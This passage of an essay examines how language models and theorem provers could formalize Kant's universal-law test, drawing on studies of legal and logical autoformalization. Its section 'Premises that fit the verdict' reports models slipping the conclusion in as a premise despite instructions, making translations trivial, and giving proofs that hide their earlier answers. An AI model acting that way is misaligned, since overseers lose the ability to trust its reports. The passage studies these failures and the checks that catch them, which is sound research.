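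A prover creates a different difficulty, because its logic may allow inferences that people don't. In KD, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie", a result known as Ross's paradox. The inference is valid because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is, but most people would hear the conclusion as offering a choice. A program that turned such a formula back into advice for Mara could mislead her.

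### Translating rules that people have already written

Legal texts provide a separate test of translation, because the rule already exists and the model only has to formalize it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used an Australian code on how telecom companies must handle complaints. Their logic allows exceptions. For example, a company must not close a complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents:

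`complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)`

`complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)`

In the comparison with an expert's rules, the models always chose the right label for obligation, permission or prohibition. Complete rules were harder because the conditions also had to match. With the best prompt, GPT-4o wrote 47 rules, of which 32 fully matched one of the expert's 52. The number of matches somewhat understates its performance, since the models sometimes found correct rules that the expert had left out.

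Inconsistent naming was a more serious problem. The expert used one symbol, `resolvable15Days`, wherever the code mentions complaints that the company can resolve within 15 days. The models wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one place and `resolvedBy15Days` in another. A prover treats these as unrelated, so a fact about one won't trigger a rule that depends on the other. Olson's `falsePromise` and `promise` would have had the same problem if Olson hadn't declared the link between them. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier symbols to reuse, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

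People don't agree on such translations either. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked alone, their versions matched in meaning for about 3% of the rules. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. An expert's version is therefore one interpretation among several, and a model that differs from it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

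Some methods deliberately let the model add to the text. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which turns traffic rules into Prolog, includes a stage called scene completion. Before writing any formulas, the model spells out the context that the rule leaves implicit, for example that the road marking makes it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane to overtake. Mara's story would need a similar stage, since it doesn't mention what clients believe. But no document establishes how clients react to excuses in the way a traffic code defines what a road marking means.

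Applying rules to cases also remains difficult. *DeonticBench* has 6,232 tasks in which a model must apply legal or policy rules to a set of facts, either directly or by writing a Prolog program. On its hardest problems, the best models in April 2026 scored 44.4% on one numerical set and had an F1 score of 46.6 out of 100 on housing law.

### Formalization since GPT-4o

Most studies of this loop between a language model and a theorem prover used models from 2024 or earlier, and models have become far better at formalization since then. With GPT-4o, 44 of 100 explanations of school science still failed Isabelle's check after ten rounds. Today's best models would probably make far fewer syntax errors in the Carmo and Jones logic.

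A mathematical proof starts from axioms and definitions that mathematicians already share. Experts can read the formal statement of a theorem to confirm that it says what they meant, and the prover checks every step from the axioms to the theorem. In the case of the confused patient, however, the deduction takes one step and the whole dispute is about the first premise. A language model that was better at proving theorems would write `O(Treat / NotAutonomous)` faster and without syntax errors, but that would not make the formula true.

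Newer models may also write better premises because they have more factual knowledge. Whether clients would stop believing Mara is a factual question, and a model with good knowledge of how businesses treat excuses could answer it more accurately than GPT-4o. Researchers would have to measure that accuracy separately, because skill with formal proofs isn't evidence of it.

Results with newer models suggest that interpretation remains a problem even when the syntax is correct. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, formalize ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for cases where two formalizations of the same provision give different answers. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure didn't disagree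 noticeably less.

Some of the disagreements come from plain mistakes. In one case, the question is whether a contract term limiting what a gym must pay for injuries is unfair. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions where the law requires only one, so its version wrongly failed to count the term as unfair.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models treated any police use as exempt, while four others, including Claude Opus 4.6, exempted it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause. Vernie and Grabmair also mention a study by Nguyen and colleagues of the EU's data protection law, in which most failures came from how the models abstracted from the text and few came from errors in logic.

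These models worked from a text, and a court can eventually decide what Article 5 means. A model that writes premises for Kant's test has only a short story about Mara and whatever it has learned about clients. Two models could interpret the story the same way, translate it correctly, and still disagree about whether her excuse would work if everyone used it.

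## What does a proof guarantee when a language model supplied its premises?

A theorem prover guarantees only that the verdict follows if the premises are true and the formulas express them correctly. This is still useful because anyone who thinks that Mara's false excuse passes the test has to reject her maxim, one of the two facts about clients, or the practical reading. But if two language models give different answers about whether clients would still believe the excuse, the prover can't determine which is right.

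Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss the same gap in mathematics, where a language model translates an ordinary proof into formulas and a checker accepts or rejects the result. They trust rejections less than acceptances, because there are many ways to mistranslate a proof and it is easy to break a good one. Even when the checker accepts the result, the translation may have added an assumption or made the argument circular. In Kant's test, careless translation errors tend to favor the wrongdoer, because the case against a maxim is a derivation of a contradiction, and the maxim passes if a bad translation breaks that derivation.

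### Missing facts, contradictory facts and missing proofs

A missing fact has the same effect. Olson's logic, FULL, permits Karli's false promise if nobody supplies the premise about belief in promises. In *Know Your Limits*, a paper on legal reasoning, the solver could answer "neutral" when the premises neither supported nor refuted a conclusion. In many cases a language model answered that a conclusion followed from a contract, but the solver answered "neutral" because the formulas lacked an assumption connecting the two. A Kantian program needs a similar answer, such as "no contradiction follows from these facts", so that users don't mistake a gap in the premises for permission.

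Prohibitions are more stable than permissions. Adding a premise can create a contradiction but can never remove one, so a maxim that fails the test will still fail whatever premises are added. This also means that adding premises can't correct a mistaken prohibition.

Contradictory premises are worse than missing ones. Anything follows from a contradiction, so FULL would find every maxim impermissible and, by its definition of obligation, every act both forbidden and obligatory. Such premises are easy to write by accident. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) identified contradictory premises in seven of the 203 problems it used from FOLIO, a published collection of logic problems.

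The same study shows that a failed search for a proof can be weak evidence that no proof exists. It included 100 problems from another collection, Multi-LogiEval, in which every question is supposed to have a yes-or-no answer. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate these problems and prove their answers, they answered "uncertain" about 27% of the time. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but in many cases there was probably a proof that the models didn't find. A Kantian program should therefore report that it is undecided unless it has either a proof of a contradiction or an example from a model finder showing that there is no contradiction.

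### An honest promise

Olson's facts about lending show how adding a true fact to a program can make it go wrong. The following case uses only the rules printed in Olson's paper, though the case itself isn't in the paper.

Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan and makes an honest promise to get money to travel. Her maxim is:

`For(Does(karli, honestPromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))`

We keep two of the facts from the proof against her false promise. B2 says that a promise brings in travel money only if the other person believes it, and B3 says that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Now we add a fact that nobody would dispute, that somebody once made a false promise:

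**B4:** `∃a₃, a₄: Does(a₃, falsePromise(a₄))`

1. By B4 and B3, nobody believes promises: `∀a₂: ¬BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂))`.
2. By B2, no promise brings in travel money: `∀a₁, a₂: ¬Causes(Does(a₁, promise(a₂)), HasTravelMoney(a₁))`.
3. An honest promise is a kind of promise, so Karli's promise to Jan doesn't get her the money.
4. In FULL, whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Olson's own proofs include what follows with the help of the background facts. So when Karli wills her maxim, she also wills that her promise does *not* get her the money.
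5. Acting on a maxim means that the act is a cause of the purpose, so she also wills that her promise *does* get her the money.
6. Nobody can will both, so the honest promise is impermissible.

The universal law plays no part in this argument. FULL forbids Karli to borrow honestly because a stranger once lied to somebody else.

Checking the facts for consistency doesn't reveal the problem, because B2, B3 and B4 are all true in a world where somebody has lied, nobody believes promises, and no promise ever gets anyone travel money. If we add another true fact, that a promise has at some point got somebody travel money, the premises contradict each other and FULL forbids everything.

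B3 is an idealization. It causes no visible problem in Olson's example because the example doesn't mention an actual false promise, and a person writing an example by hand can leave such promises out. But language models have learned about many broken promises, so a model asked to list relevant facts about promising could easily mention that some people break their promises. Adding that fact would make the program's verdicts worse even though it is true, and adding more facts couldn't correct them.

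The words "few" and "most" that Olson plans to add to the logic would help, but a repair is also possible with only "all" and "some". We can replace B3 with the claim that *if everyone* who wants travel money makes a false promise, nobody believes promises:

`(∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))) → ∀a₂: ¬BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂))`

One past lie doesn't make the "if" part true, so the honest promise passes. The false promise still fails, but now only because Karli wills the universal law, as Kant intended.

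The new premise is plausible, but it can't be checked as easily as B3, which was false. The new premise's "if" part is exactly the universal law of Karli's false promise, so the premise is a prediction about the test's imagined world, which nobody has ever observed. F2 in the proof against Mara, the premise that clients stop believing the excuse if everyone in her position uses it, has the same form.

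### A goal reached by other means

Singh's definition of an effective maxim, which requires the goal to be true exactly when the person wills the maxim, has a related flaw. We can see it only if we assume the definition of well-formedness has been repaired, because the unrepaired definition prohibits everything.

As printed, Singh's definition of "effective" has to hold at every world. Take the maxim "When it rains, I will take an umbrella to stay dry". In some world it rains, you leave your umbrella at home, and a friend drives you to work. You stay dry without acting on the maxim, so it isn't effective. It therefore can't be universalized, and the rule prohibits taking an umbrella.

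We could read the definition more generously, as covering only worlds where everyone acts on the maxim, but then it has the opposite problem of permitting a maxim it should prohibit. Suppose everyone in Lena's position makes false promises and no colleague lends her the 300 euros for her rent, but her aunt gives her the money. Lena's goal is true in that world, so her false promise counts as effective there. Singh's rule prohibits only maxims that are ineffective in *every* world where everyone acts on them, so it permits Lena's. To prohibit it, somebody would have to add the premise that she can't get the money any other way, which may well be false.

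Singh's example about lying avoids this problem because it stipulates that the liar's goal requires somebody to believe the lie, whereas having 300 euros doesn't require anyone to believe a lie. FULL handles the case of Lena's aunt correctly because `Causes` is about the act itself, and a gift from an aunt doesn't make the promise a cause of anything.

### Premises that fit the verdict

The errors so far have been accidental, but a language model could also choose premises because they lead to a verdict it is already biased toward. In Mara's case, F2 leads to a prohibition, while the claim that clients would still believe the excuse, because most late freelancers really are ill, leads to permission. Both are plausible and consistent with the rest of her story. The prover's output doesn't show whether the model wrote F2 because the evidence supports it or because its training biased it toward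 prohibiting lies.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut looked for this kind of behavior in their 303 logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote formulas and proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In some runs, the researchers gave the models each problem twice, asking once for a proof that the conclusion is true and once for a proof that it is false. A faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of these proofs.

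The results were fairly encouraging. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A third model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 77% of 124 wrong answers as resting on faithful translations. Unfaithful translations accounted for 35% of the wrong answers when the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and 16% without the hint, but these figures come from only 29 unfaithful cases.

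The models did worse when the researchers separated the two jobs, as a Kantian hybrid would. One call to the model produced the formulas, and another received them with an instruction to write a proof without changing them. Definite answers were right in 70% to 91% of cases, compared with 94% to 98% when the model did both jobs at once and chose its own answer. GPT-5 often added premises despite the instruction. The researchers analyzed 105 of these additions:

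| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the problem did not state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the problem or in common knowledge | 13 |
| A premise that made the others contradictory | 12 |
| Something else unfaithful | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. A Kantian program could prevent them by leaving the proof to an ordinary automated prover, which can't write premises. A refinement loop would bring the problem back, because the model would have to write new premises whenever a proof failed. The 17 cases of common knowledge also show why a blanket ban on added premises wouldn't work, since supplying unstated facts is one of the main reasons to use a language model for Kant's test.

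DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the formulas at the second step. Its errors were in the original translation, where they are harder to detect. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further premise connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The final answer was correct, and the model that checked the translations didn't detect the problem.

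Another example suggests that a proof may not give a model's actual reasons. DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. In its written reasoning, the model reached "uncertain", but it then answered "true". The correct answer was "false". Someone who saw only the proof would not know that the model had earlier reached a different answer.

We can't infer how often this happens from two selected examples. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the answer, as with the thinking traces in *MoReBench*.

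A model is also unlikely to be biased toward one answer to a logic problem about medals. On a moral question, it has usually learned which verdict people expect and may be biased toward it, so the low rate of forced proofs may not hold for Mara's excuse.

Researchers could test this by asking a model twice for the relevant facts about Mara's clients, once to show that her maxim fails and once to show that it passes. If both lists are convincing, the differences between them show which facts somebody has to investigate. A program could also query the model about how clients usually react to reports of illness before mentioning Mara or lying. The model might still infer the question's purpose, but it would have more difficulty fitting the facts to a verdict.

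### How small errors add up

Even a model without any such bias has to get several things right at once. The proof against Mara needs a suitable maxim, two true facts, and faithful translations of all three. Suppose the model gets the maxim right 90% of the time, each fact 95% of the time, and each translation 97% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one place doesn't make a mistake elsewhere more or less likely, the chance that everything is right is:

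`0.90 × 0.95² × 0.97³ ≈ 0.74`

For a maxim that needs two facts, the chance of a flawless proof would be 74%, even though the prover never makes a mistake. If the maxim needed five facts, the chance would fall to 58%. Perfect translation would raise the two-fact figure only to 81%.

The independence assumption is probably false. A model that misreads Mara's story is likely to choose facts that match its misreading, so errors will often occur together. If they do, more than 74% of the proofs will be free of errors. With these rates, the figure must lie between 71% and 90%, however the errors are related.

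A flawed proof can also reach the right verdict, as happened with DeepSeek-R1's answer about the Olympics. If half of the flawed proofs reached the right verdict, 87% of all verdicts would be right, but about 15% of those right verdicts would rest on a flawed proof. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would therefore make the proofs look better than they are.

### What different checks can catch

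Researchers have several ways to look for these errors, and each has a different blind spot:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model finder | Contradictory facts, and facts that would stop the agent's plan from working even once | False facts that are consistent with everything else |
| Removing premises one by one | Unused premises, and proofs that don't depend on the universal law | False premises that the proof needs |
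| Translation back into words | Formulas that differ from the original sentences | False sentences, and errors that survive the translation back |
| Comparing several maxims | Verdicts that depend on one choice of wording | Relevant features that every version omits |
| Independent models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share |
| Human review | Any of these errors, in principle | Errors that the reviewer overlooks or agrees with |

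A model finder would catch the problem with Karli's honest promise if it checked her plan against the facts before the program added the universal law, because B2, B3 and B4 together imply that no promise gets her the money. A conflict at that stage must come from the facts or from a plan that could never work, and neither would make the act wrong.

It also helps to look at the situation the model finder produces, since it can be very odd. As evidence that Kant's rule is consistent, Singh reports an example with one world and two people. A reader who learned that B2, B3 and B4 are consistent only in a world where promises never bring in travel money would see at once that something was wrong with them.

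Removing premises is even simpler, since the program only has to delete one at a time and rerun the proof. Mara's proof fails without F1, F2 or the universal law, as it should. The proof against Karli's false promise still works without the universal law, and Singh's proof against lying still works without the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. The method would also expose most of GPT-5's additions, because a proof with its conclusion among the premises doesn't need any other premise. But it can't show whether F2 is true, because a proof can depend on a false premise.

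### Translating formulas back into words

Checking a translation is harder because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites audits that found missing and added assumptions in existing mathematical formalizations whose formulas were well formed. *FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways to mistranslate a reasoning step. The model may turn a valid step into a false formula, turn an invalid step into a true one, or change the meaning in some other way. A model that silently improves a bad argument defeats the purpose of checking it. If Lena's reasoning relied on a mistake and the model corrected it in translation, the prover would verify the corrected argument instead of hers.

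Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation by reversing it. A language model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into words, and then translates those words into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong and the program repairs that one, for up to three rounds. The researchers used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. These are the shares of rules whose two formulas were equivalent:

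| Rules and translating model | Before repair | After repair, same model finds the error | After repair, Claude finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | — |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | — |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 95% |

Equivalent formulas are some evidence of a faithful translation, but not very strong. The researchers used a smaller language model to compare each original rule with its translation back into words. By this comparison, across all the repair methods, the meaning had changed seriously in 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. The smaller model makes mistakes, so the exact rates aren't reliable.

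The method can't detect an omission that both translations preserve. If a model leaves "was not ill" out of Mara's maxim, the resulting formula translates into words as "anyone who is late claims illness to keep the contract." Translating this sentence back gives the same formula, so the solver reports that the two formulas are equivalent. A person who compared the sentence with Mara's story would notice that it no longer describes a lie.

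The repair loop often couldn't fix certain rules, including those with exceptions. The translation back into words sometimes turned an exception into a positive statement, so the next formula had the opposite meaning. Maxims often need exceptions too, such as one for promises made under duress.

Quan and colleagues use fixed rules instead of a language model to turn formulas back into words, then score how similar the result is to the original sentence. Fixed rules can't fill in what the formula has lost. In one of their examples, a formula leaves out the role of a building, and the resulting sentence also omits the building. The similarity score is a weaker part of the method, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can still score as very similar.

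None of this tests whether a sentence is true. "Clients stop believing the excuse if everyone uses it" can keep its meaning through any number of translations and still be false. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* describes an approach that links parts of a text to the corresponding parts of the formal version and labels each link as faithful or not. In Mara's case, the maxim would link to sentences in her story, but F1 and F2 would link to nothing, because the model supplied them from general knowledge. A program could mark such premises for somebody to check.

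### More maxims, more models and human reviewers

A program can test a maxim by asking the model for several versions and running the proof on each. If they all fail, the verdict doesn't depend on which version was chosen. If the results differ, someone needs to judge the detail that made the difference, such as whether the ambulance driver's appointment with his boss is really part of his reason for using the siren. The program shouldn't decide by counting passes and failures, because a model can produce any number of tailored versions that pass. One failed version shouldn't be enough to forbid the act either, since almost any act has some bad description that fails.

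It is also useful to change irrelevant details and check that the maxim stays the same, for example by making Mara a man who designs websites. The maxim should change if her story becomes Ben's, in which the illness is real. Another useful check is to test an innocent maxim with the same facts. Once B4 was among the facts, testing an honest promise alongside Karli's false one would show that B3 is too strong. All these comparisons miss a relevant feature that the model never mentions in any version.

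A second model may find errors that the first one missed. When Claude took over finding the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, more rules passed and each repair needed fewer model calls. This is good evidence for using a second model, but the improvement may not come from independence itself. GPT-5.2 had attributed the error to the initial translation in 83% of the traffic repairs and 97% of the wildlife repairs, and Amrollahi and colleagues traced most of this to a prompt that told it to examine that step first. With a prompt to consider all the steps together, it attributed errors to the initial translation far less often.

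Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share sources of error. If two models each get F2 wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1%. But if both have learned the same mistaken belief about clients from similar texts, both may be wrong in the full 10%, in which case asking the second model adds nothing. They might also share a tendency to choose facts that lead to the conclusion that lying is wrong.

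People can in principle catch every kind of error, but Tanswell and Berg argue that checking a machine's work is a poor use of human attention. Mathematicians know what mistakes other mathematicians tend to make, while a language model can make a mistake anywhere and write it up convincingly. They add that review may become harder as models improve, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. They do not measure these effects, and their argument is weaker when a reviewer can leave the deduction to a prover and read only the premises.

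A Kantian proof is well suited to such a review because it is short. In Mara's case, the reviewer has to judge one maxim and two facts. This is manageable for a single decision, but probably not for thousands a day. The reviewer also needs the right knowledge. A logician can confirm that the formula for F2 matches the English sentence, but someone who has worked with freelancers can better judge whether clients would stop believing the excuse. Even then, a reviewer who already thinks Mara's lie is wrong may accept F2 because it supports that conclusion.
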